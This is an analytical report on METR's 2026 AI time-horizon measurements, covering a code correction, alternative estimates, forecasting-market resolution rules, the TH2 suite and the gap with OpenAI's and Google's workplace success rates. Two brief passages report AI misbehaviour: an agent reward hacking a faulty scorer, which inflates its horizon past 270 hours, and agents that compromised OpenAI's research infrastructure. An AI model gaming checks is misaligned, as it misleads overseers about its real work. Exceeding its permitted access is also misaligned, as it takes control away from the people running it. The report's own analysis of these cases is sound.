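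METR first published Opus 4.6's time horizon as 14.5 hours on 20 February. On 3 March, according to its update log, METR corrected a mistake in its code, which lowered the figure by 17 percent to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The mistake was that the code penalized steep slopes in proportion to the square of the slope. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but METR had no good reason to pull these slopes towards zero.

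The penalty flattened each model's curve around the middle of the data, which shortened the 50 percent horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of the tasks at the middle of the suite's range. With a slope of 0.6, its curve crosses 50 percent 3.66 doublings of task length beyond that point. If the penalty reduces the slope by 5 percent, to 0.57, the crossing moves to 3.85 doublings, which makes the horizon 14 percent too long. For a model that passes 60 percent at the middle, the same error adds only about 2.5 percent. The mistake therefore had little effect on most models' 50 percent horizons until they approached the top of the suite.

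The correction mattered a lot for Manifold's market on the best horizon of 2026, which has fixed thresholds at 10, 12, 14 and 16 hours, among others. In February, Opus 4.6 passed the 12-hour and 14-hour thresholds. After the correction it passed neither, missing the 12-hour threshold by a minute.

The market's rules allow its creator to resolve a threshold early once a model has passed it, and they don't cover corrections. A creator who did so in February would have paid out on a record that METR revised downwards within two weeks. A trader could still argue for yes, because METR did measure 14.5 hours and the rules don't specify whether the first published figure or the current one counts. If the deadline had been in April, this dispute could have decided who got paid. It lost most of its importance in November, when METR reported a record far above both thresholds, provided the creator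 accepts results from a new set of tasks.

Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* avoided the problem. It uses the highest horizon "as reported by METR as of April 30, 2026" for models released by the end of February, so the corrected figure counts. The correction also made no difference to the answer, because 14.5 hours and 12 hours both fall in the answer range of 8 to 16 hours.

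### Other analyses of the same runs

METR published its note on modelling choices later in March, partly because one mistake had raised the possibility of others. The note's author, Alexander Barry, found that most of the reasonable alternatives shortened the estimated horizons of recent models. The alternatives gave the following estimates for Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
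| As first published in February | 14 h 30 min |
| With the slope penalty removed | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely is. The alternatives in the table all lower the estimate, but accounting for failed human attempts would raise it.

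Comparing horizons measured on all tasks with those measured on private tasks alone shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. About 15 percent of TH1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench research-engineering tasks. On four of those five, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent. Leaving out the public tasks shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by almost five hours but changed most other models' horizons by no more than 10 percent.

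That pattern could mean that a model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimisation tasks. METR thought the scores were probably legitimate and that the difference was mainly due to the small number of tasks.

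Barry's adjustment for noise uses a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Barry first estimated that one person's time on a task is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and an expert's estimate of the time by about 2.9. Random errors this large make the longest recorded lengths too long on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overstated.

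Nobody can remove the noise to see what the horizon would be without it, but Barry could add more. For each noise level λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much noise as the data already contain, Barry created 200 altered datasets and refitted the horizons. The fitted relation was:

h(λ) = h × e^(bλ)

Here h is the published horizon and b measures how strongly noise inflates it. Setting λ to −1 estimates the horizon without noise, h × e^(−b). For Opus 4.6, that estimate is 36 percent below the published figure, so b is about 0.45.

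The extrapolation is fragile because it extends a trend from data with extra noise to data with none. Adding one more increment of noise raised Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent. Barry could not rule out a true correction anywhere between 0 and 60 percent, and warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

Markets resolve on METR's official figure, so traders need to consider whether METR will change its method before a question closes, rather than which analysis is best. A change would be reasonable, because the version with a shared slope predicted held-out results best in METR's own test. With that version, Opus 4.6 would also have missed the 10-hour threshold.

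### Readings above 16 hours

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Mythos Preview has an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A model's 50 percent horizon is usually five times its 80 percent horizon, which would put Mythos Preview's at about 15.5 hours, just inside the range METR considers reliable. If the ratio were about ten, as it is for Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon would be about 31 hours, far outside that range.

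Thirteen of the 18 thresholds in the 2026 record market require a figure above 16 hours. Several are only an hour apart, such as 20, 21 and 22 hours, and TH1.1 was far too imprecise to distinguish such values even for Opus 4.6. The rules count whatever METR measures, so an unreliable figure can resolve these thresholds just as a reliable one can.

Another Manifold market depends even more directly on the unreliable figure. It resolves to the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon for the first Claude Mythos model on METR's chart, and its creator wanted to know whether reliability was improving. If the 50 percent horizon is 16 hours, the ratio is 5.2, which would suggest a return to the ratios of early 2025. If it is 30 hours, the ratio is 9.7, which would suggest almost no change since Opus 4.6, but TH1.1 can't reliably distinguish a 16-hour horizon from a 30-hour one.

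The same page links to a question about whether any model will exceed an 80 percent horizon of three hours in 2026. Mythos Preview exceeded three hours by six minutes, a narrow margin for an estimate that depends on the choice of curve. But at least TH1.1 has many tasks both shorter and longer than three hours.

### Missing, late and disputed figures

A question can also fail because METR publishes nothing that answers it. Manifold has had markets on the horizons of individual models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but in May METR still had no published figure for the last two. A question about the longest horizon METR has published is less likely to fail this way, because it can be resolved without figures for unmeasured models. However, that record can fall behind what the best models do.

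The table compares how three questions deal with late figures, new tasks and doubtful cases.

| Question | Late figures | New tasks | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best horizon in 2026 | No grace period | No rule | No rule |
| Best horizon of models released by February 2026 | Count if METR reports them by 30 April | METR's most comprehensive set of tasks counts | The creator may void the market if METR reports only subsets |
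| Doubling time in 2026 | The judge may include models released in 2026 and evaluated later | A clear successor of comparable difficulty replaces the old suite | Eli Lifland decides, and scores can be adjusted for contamination |

A grace period is worth having because METR's evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and publication can take much longer. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR added it to the chart on 3 February. A question about 2025 that closed on 31 December would have excluded its result.

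Manifold's market on the best model released by the end of August 2026 had a two-month buffer, until the end of October, but that was still too short. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's plot stopped with Mythos in May. The next update, with longer tasks, appeared on 20 November, three weeks after the buffer ended. Anyone resolving the market on time had to rely on the old plot, and the market's answer ranges have a boundary at 16 hours, where METR says the measurements stop being reliable.

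None of the three questions has a specific rule for reward hacking, which can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. METR's lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, would not set a record, but the figure that counts cheating as success, more than 270 hours, would pass every threshold in the 2026 market. A creator would presumably use the lower figure, since an agent that exploits a faulty scoring program hasn't done the work. But METR publishes both figures and warns about their sensitivity, so the wording "as measured by METR" doesn't specify which one to use.

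The doubling-time question comes closest to having a rule for this. It bars AI systems from unfair advantages over the people who did the tasks, and lets the judge adjust or disqualify scores if training on the test material substantially raised them. Under that rule, the judge would have had to decide whether Opus 4.6's RE-Bench scores were suspicious, which could have determined whether its time horizon counted as 12 hours or 7 hours 11 minutes.

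Some question creators decide ambiguous cases themselves. One Manifold market on AI events in 2026 includes the answer "The METR time horizon will exceed 40 hours", and its creator promises to settle ambiguities by "best judgement". The answer doesn't specify a success rate or a task suite, so traders have to predict the creator's judgement as well as what METR will publish. The same market lets people bet on whether the creator will still consider the time horizon an important benchmark.

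In Jurkovic's poll, METR staff put the chance of a clear resolution at 60 percent, and Manifold's traders noticed that this left a 40 percent chance of an ambiguous one.

That 40 percent matters because the forecasts may leave out those cases. Traders get their stakes back when Manifold voids a market, so they have a reason to consider only the cases in which it resolves. The METR poll was explicitly conditional in the same way. But models are most likely to outgrow the tasks in a year of fast progress, so the cases that resolve may be the slower ones. The staff gave a 29 percent chance of a horizon above 32 hours if METR could still report a comparable number. If the chance was 60 percent in the cases where it couldn't, the overall chance would be 0.6 × 29 + 0.4 × 60, or about 41 percent. The 60 percent is invented, but any figure above 29 would put the overall chance above 29 percent too.

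Questions about the growth rate are less likely to end without an answer. The doubling-time question uses the records from the 12 months before the latest record-setting release. If METR had stopped publishing in May, a judge could still have calculated a doubling time and resolved the question, but the figure for "2026" would have covered May 2025 to May 2026 and left out more than half of 2026.

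### TH2 and the successor clause

METR responded to saturation with TH2. Kinniment and colleagues introduced it in the November update, whose title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

METR still reports a horizon and a trend in hours of human work, but those hours are now based mostly on estimates, because METR formally timed people on only three of the new tasks. It scores the tasks that rely heavily on judgement separately, so the horizon still mainly measures work with checkable results.

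This separation could cause problems under rules like those of the February market, which would use the result for METR's most comprehensive set of tasks but might void the market if METR published only separate results for different subsets. In November, METR published a horizon for one kind of work and ratings for another. Most traders would probably accept the horizon as the headline figure, but a strict reader could object that it no longer covers all the tasks on which METR tests autonomy, and the rules allow the market's creator to agree.

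The doubling-time question moves to a new suite only if that suite is a clear successor "with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". METR could test this by scoring the same models on both suites and comparing their horizons, but only models with horizons of perhaps a few hours to 16 hours would give a useful comparison. The strongest models are beyond the range of TH1.1, and older ones would fail nearly every long task in TH2.

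If the judge accepts TH2, the fairest calculation would use only models scored on it, because mixing the two suites would count any difference between them as growth. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, or 0.63 doublings. If a shift of that size affected only the latest model in a year with three real doublings, simply comparing the first and last records would give a doubling time of 3.3 months instead of 4, which is two answer ranges away on the market. If the judge rejects TH2, the last usable record is Mythos Preview's from May.

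Faisal's figure of a work week for GPT-6 Astra is rough, and the 2026 record market has thresholds at 36, 40 and 45 hours, all of which a person might describe as about a work week. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow from 36 to 45 hours in about five weeks. An error in the estimated human times that affects all the long tasks could easily be larger than the gap between these thresholds.

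The result also depends on how precisely METR specifies the tasks. Cotra wrote in March that agents already seemed to have a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a C compiler. A suite of such projects would have given a much higher figure than TH1.1, with the same models and the same definition of a time horizon. A successor clause that compares difficulty at each task length would account for a switch to such a suite, unlike a rule that simply counts METR's latest number.

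### Is a month of work one task?

METR can add longer tasks only if suitable ones exist. It requires each task to be a single coherent piece of work, and Cotra doubts that many software projects lasting months would qualify.

Short tasks are clearly hard to divide, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide. But whoever writes the game's logic will need to know how the graphics work, so one person will probably finish the job fastest.

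In a month-long project, by contrast, several people can build different parts at the same time, such as an online shop's checkout and its inventory panel, and they may benefit from writing down how the parts fit together. Cotra suggests that most projects of many months may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be doing a real year-long task, but such cases seem rare.

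If Cotra is right, the time horizon could rise very quickly once agents can manage the pieces of a project. They would have to rely on written records instead of one worker's memory of the whole project, but they can keep far more detailed records than people do because they are cheap to run and don't tire of the work.

Dividing a long project into short tasks may itself be too long a task for agents. Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might be a two-month task, in which case agents would still need a horizon of about two months to split it.

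One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring tasks instead by the calendar time a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, team time and solo time are nearly the same, because extra people can't help much. For longer tasks, the two could diverge quickly.

Suppose that above 20 hours, quadrupling the solo time only doubles the team's time. A project that takes one person 320 hours would then take the team 80. If models' horizons in team time keep doubling every four months, their horizons in solo time double every four months up to 20 hours and every two months after that. The solo trend would appear to accelerate sharply even though the team trend hadn't changed. Cotra notes that if the proposal is right, solo horizons should have started growing faster than exponentially in about March 2026. The 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November isn't a clear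 sign of this, but its interval is too wide to exclude it.

Team time would be hard to measure. At the $200 to $350 an hour that METR paid for its newest baselines, one attempt by five people working two 40-hour weeks would cost between $80,000 and $140,000. The time would also depend on the size of the team, how well its members knew each other and how well the work was divided. METR would have to standardise all of this before it could compare two projects.

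Switching to team time would also leave the existing questions without an answer, because they all assume the time one person needs. In the example above, a horizon of 80 hours in team time would describe a project four times as large as 80 hours of one person's work. A suite measured in team time would therefore fail the requirement that tasks of the same length be comparably difficult. For markets with no successor clause, the creator would have to choose between the old scale, which METR might no longer publish, and a new one on which the thresholds mean something else.

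## Is the time horizon drifting away from autonomy in real work?

METR's trend implies that in November 2026 the best AI agents had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 43 hours. That month OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish its own researchers' tasks without help, and those estimates imply a 50% chance on tasks of only about two hours. For a forecaster, whether this gap is growing matters more than its size. The evidence on growth is more limited, but most of it is consistent with a steady gap.

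### Fixed delay or drift

A workplace horizon, by analogy with METR's, is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which agents finish half of real tasks unaided. Suppose METR's horizon is 30 times as long as the workplace horizon and both double every 3.6 months. A factor of 30 is about 4.9 doublings, so the workplace horizon reaches a given length about 18 months after METR's does. METR's trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027, so the workplace horizon would reach 200 hours at the start of 2029.

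Drift is growth in the ratio of METR's horizon to the workplace horizon, and it happens when the workplace horizon doubles more slowly. If METR's horizon doubles every D months and the workplace horizon every W months, the ratio doubles every 1/(1/D − 1/W) months. For D = 3.6 and W = 7, that is every 7.4 months. The table starts from a METR horizon of 43 hours and a ratio of 30.

| Months from November 2026 | METR's horizon | Workplace horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Workplace horizon, doubling every 7 months | Ratio in the slower case |
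|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 30 |
| 12 | 430 hours | 14 hours | 4.7 hours | 92 |
| 24 | 4,400 hours | 150 hours | 15 hours | 280 |

In the slower case, the workplace horizon's delay behind METR's grows over time. METR's horizon passed the present workplace level 18 months ago, but the workplace horizon will take another 34 months to reach METR's present level. The workplace horizon reaches 200 hours in early 2031, two years later than it would with a fixed delay.

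Drift is in one way easier to measure than the size of the gap, because constant errors cancel out. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error in METR's human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction while barely changing the doubling time. If an error of that size affected only METR's side, a measured 30-fold gap could really be anywhere from 13-fold to 69-fold, but its growth would look the same. Measuring growth takes time, though. With doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months, the gap less than doubles in seven months, the period OpenAI's data cover.

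### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand work to coding agents throughout the day, which gives the company a large supply of real tasks. For *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

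OpenAI published a second report in the series, *Research acceleration*, on 18 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method to compare success without human intervention in March and October.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

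METR's logistic curve can turn these figures into rough workplace horizons. If we treat the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, each month's two success rates determine a horizon and a slope. Another option is to fix the slope in both months at 0.6, the average on METR's first suite.

| Workplace horizon | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
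| 50 percent, separate slopes | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 50 percent, slope of 0.6 | 40 min | 2 h 33 min | 3.6 months |
| 80 percent, separate slopes | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 80 percent, slope of 0.6 | 8 min | 31 min | 3.6 months |

METR's trend line implies a 50 percent horizon of about 9 hours in March and 35 hours in October. With the slope held at 0.6, both figures are 14 times the workplace horizon for the same month, which corresponds to a constant delay of about 14 months. With separate slopes, the ratio rises from 11 in March to 16 in October, which would be mild drift.

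The 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the choice of slope, because both groups of tasks are far longer than that horizon and the curve has to be extended a long way down to reach it. If agents had succeeded on 30 percent of the 4-to-8-hour tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the slope would have matched March's, and this worse result would have raised the 80 percent horizon from 16 minutes to 36. On METR's own data, a slope shared by all models predicted new results better than separate slopes did. That is some reason to prefer the steadier rows of the table, though nobody has shown that the same holds for OpenAI's tasks.

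Some of the 14-fold gap may reflect a difference in whose time is measured. METR's task lengths are the times newcomers take, and on METR's internal code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the time "a human" would take. If that human is a researcher who already knows the code, two hours and 13 minutes could correspond to 11 to 40 hours of a newcomer's time, and the upper part of that range would close the gap entirely. On the other hand, language models' estimates of human times for the WeirdML benchmark were three to eight times the creator's own. If an AI overestimated OpenAI's task lengths to the same degree, the workplace horizon would be even shorter than it looks.

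OpenAI reported in September that researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer work, and cautioned in November that such changes could affect the success rates. The figures understate how much the agents improved if researchers gave them harder tasks within each group, but overstate it if researchers learned which tasks agents tend to fail and stopped delegating those.

Success rates differ enough between kinds of work for a change in the mix of tasks to matter. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model. If all tasks were of these two kinds, moving a fifth of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by 11 points without any change in the agents. More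 than 40 percent of tasks would have to move to explain the whole 23-point rise on 2-to-4-hour tasks, which seems too large a shift. OpenAI could mostly settle how much of the rise comes from the mix by giving each new agent the same sample of March's tasks.

Agents also finish many tasks with human help, which the unassisted rates don't count. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so total success was more than twice the unassisted rate. If that still held in October, agents with some help were finishing over 70 percent of these tasks. METR's runs allow no help, so the unassisted rate is the fair comparison with a time horizon, but it is a poor measure of how useful the agents are.

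### Google's figures and Naam's ratios

Google has published similar data in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared both companies' data with benchmark-based forecasts at 80 percent success. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 41 times Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

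Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, and calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes that separate slopes give in the table above.

Naam thinks benchmark makers choose tidier tasks than those in real work, even in computer science, because they need tasks that a machine can grade as right or wrong. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. Naam considers the charts badly misleading about present ability and future growth, but credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it.

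The evidence that the gap is large is stronger than the evidence that it is widening. Four months is a very short test period. At METR's pace, a horizon would slightly more than double in that time, but a five-point change in a single success rate was enough to move OpenAI's 80 percent horizon by that much. The slow growth Naam found could be real, or it could equally reflect how the curve bends between groups of tasks.

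Naam estimated the benchmark figures by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into equivalent METR horizons, so they aren't METR's own measurements. The conversion assumes that the past relation between the index and the horizon still holds, including at lengths where METR had few tasks to check it against.

As a check on this result, METR's November trend implies a 50 percent horizon of about 26 hours on 1 September. An 80 percent horizon is usually about a fifth as long, or roughly 5 hours, while Naam's figure for the same success rate is 26.7 hours. METR's update covers public models, so stronger restricted models might account for some of the difference. Using 5 hours instead of 26.7 shrinks the gap from 133-fold to about 26-fold at OpenAI, and from 177-fold to about 35-fold at Google. The ratios for matched models need much less correction, because they imply benchmark horizons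 of 6 to 7 hours, close to the 5 hours implied by METR's trend.

Naam responds in an addendum to the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead. The article uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI has, and Naam calls on it to do so. If Anthropic is ahead, that could explain why the best models have longer horizons than the ones OpenAI and Google describe, but not the 33-fold difference between benchmark and workplace results for the same models. Anthropic would need to be about 18 months ahead of OpenAI for its agents to have a workplace horizon 33 times as long, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forum user Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is not that far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

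The objection that some real tasks are impossible is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, or to fix a fault whose cause lies in a system the agent can't reach. METR made sure that each task in its first suite had been completed by at least one person, but nobody can do that for requests made during ordinary work.

Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens an 80 percent horizon. Suppose 15 percent of delegated tasks can't be done. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94 percent of the possible ones, which means odds of success of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. At a slope of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is only a fifth as long as it would be without the impossible tasks, while the 50 percent horizon falls by about a third. If a fifth or more of the tasks are impossible, the agent has no 80 percent horizon,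 however capable it is.

A constant share of impossible tasks would widen the gap once but not keep widening it. However, researchers may give agents more speculative work as the agents improve, which could raise that share. A rise from zero to 15 percent would cancel about eight months of progress at 80 percent success but only about two months at 50 percent. The separate-slope rows of the table have this pattern, with the 50 percent horizon growing quickly and the 80 percent horizon hardly moving. But we can't tell from OpenAI's data whether this is the reason or whether agents are becoming relatively less reliable on short tasks. The 50 percent workplace horizon is therefore safer for testing drift, although the 80 percent horizon is closer to the reliability an employer needs before leaving an agent to work alone.

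### METR's costlier tasks

Comparing results within METR's own tasks avoids the problem of changing delegation, because every model attempts the same work. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues split the tasks by cost. Results on the higher-cost tasks were closer to OpenAI's workplace results, and the doubling times were similar.

Horizons on cheap and costly tasks have similar doubling times, which suggests that costly work is harder by a roughly constant factor and so lags by a fixed delay. If developers were mainly improving their models on cheap tasks, which are the easiest to train on, horizons on those tasks should double faster than on costly ones. This similarity is the most direct evidence so far against rapid drift.

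Splitting the tasks by cost can't rule out slower drift. The 95 percent interval for METR's latest doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months with all the tasks included, and each group has less data. Doubling times of 3 months on cheap tasks and 4.5 on costly ones would both fit inside that interval, yet the ratio between the two horizons would double every nine months. Even the costlier tasks are ones METR chose and prepared, unlike the requests OpenAI's researchers make.

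### Has real use kept pace?

For a while, the best-known evidence on AI in real software work was METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. The best models of early 2025 had 50 percent horizons of about an hour, so models with horizons that long could evidently still make skilled people slower.

That result is now out of date. A follow-up METR study found that newer models speed developers up. The measured uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 was probably too low, because developers who expected AI to help stayed away or withheld certain tasks. Many also ran several agents at once, so the time one task took no longer showed how fast they were working. METR now considers the trial design unreliable and has been exploring other methods, such as using software to analyse transcripts of coding agents. The change from a slowdown to a speed-up shows that practical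 value rose along with the horizon, but it doesn't provide a growth rate to compare with the horizon's.

METR's estimate that Anthropic has been progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, implies a much larger effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to speed up the researchers themselves to double the company's pace. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.)

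Cotra attributes AI progress to better software and more computing power. If software normally contributes half of that progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributes two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

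Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes increasingly more labour. This brings Cotra's estimate of the required increase to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

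The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR's range for the speed-up, as Mowshowitz reports it, is roughly 1.3 to 3. Putting 1.3 through the first two steps gives a labour uplift of 2.1 to 2.6, and putting 3 through them gives 16 to 25. Self-reports of 12 therefore fit the upper part of the range, but an uplift of 2 or 3 would also be compatible with METR's findings.

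A survey at OpenAI points to the lower end. The median researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. The true figure could be higher, though still far below 12, if respondents assumed they would still have older agents.

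Grendel1209 also considers OpenAI's data evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had risen by about 900 percent since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen enough to suggest, if read naively, an eightfold gain. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If agents were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, a competitor with comparable models should show a similar effect.

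Experiments are an imperfect measure of that, since they need computing power as well as people. In Cotra's model, more labour produces better ideas and better-designed experiments even if the number of experiments is fixed. OpenAI had also sharply cut some of its training after 20 July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Still, the amount of code grew to eight times what it was while the number of experiments hardly grew, which is a good reason not to treat code output as a measure of research.

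The Anthropic assessment is also limited as evidence about drift. METR reported the speed-up using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from benchmarks, so a faster rise on it can't show that real work kept pace with benchmarks. The evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration could show this, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that conclusion. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

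Agents can speed up work a lot even if their workplace horizon is short. Suppose a researcher gives agents four tasks that would each take a person three hours, then spends 15 minutes checking each result. At October's 46 percent success rate, the agents complete about 5.5 hours' worth of work for one hour of the researcher's time. At March's 23 percent, they complete about half as much. The gain comes from running many attempts and recognising the good ones, so it can grow quickly while people remain closely involved. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Between then and October, the median researcher's daily use rose from just over $600 to $2,400 at the prices outside customers pay, though a switch to more expensive models may explain part of the rise.

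Agents have also finished some very large projects alone, including the C compiler and the game port that Cotra described in March. In July, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported that AI systems were completing week-long programming tasks. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

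Clear instructions probably make an enormous difference, which would help explain how agents managed these achievements despite a 35 percent success rate on 4-to-8-hour tasks. A compiler has a published language standard and thousands of existing programs to test it on, so an agent can work for weeks and find its own mistakes without asking anyone. A researcher's half-day request, however, may depend on a conversation from the previous afternoon. The successes people choose to report also show only the longest task an agent has managed, while a time horizon takes failures into account.

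Import AI also describes an Anthropic test, outside ordinary software, of how well its models could get a four-legged robot to do a set of tasks. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do any of them alone, and people working with the model needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one by itself in under ten minutes. This suggests that the gains of those nine months extended beyond METR's kind of task. However, one small set of tasks can't establish a doubling time, and it is unusually easy to see whether a robot has succeeded.

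### Does training on checkable tasks cause drift?

Reinforcement learning is the most commonly proposed cause of drift. It works best on tasks a program can check, and Newsroom America reports that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Developers who train mostly on checkable tasks would therefore raise METR's horizon faster than the workplace horizon.

The similar doubling times for METR's cheap and costly tasks don't support this explanation, and OpenAI's success rates by kind of work don't fit it neatly either. Agents succeeded at only a quarter of the work on serving code, although this is programming whose correctness and speed can be tested. They succeeded at 79 percent of the work on monitoring training runs, which involves judging whether a strange curve is a real problem. The comparison is rough because the serving tasks may have been longer, but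 it suggests that knowledge of a company's own large and complicated systems can matter as much as whether a program can check the result.

Missing context, the selection of tidy tasks for benchmarks, and impossible requests at work explain the size of the gap better than they explain growth in it. Each makes real work harder by some factor, and none of those factors has to grow over time. Missing context may even become less of a problem, because agents can read a company's records much faster than a new employee can. METR's messiness scores and its study of maintainers' reviews are also consistent with a constant factor, though neither rules out a slower trend in real work.

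Training on checkable tasks remains the most plausible cause of future drift, because the work it affects least is mostly missing from the data. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in 2026, and people still set the company's research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Success rates on delegated tasks don't measure how well agents would do the work that researchers keep. The ratio between the two horizons could therefore stay constant on delegated tasks even if agents made little progress on the decisions people still make themselves.
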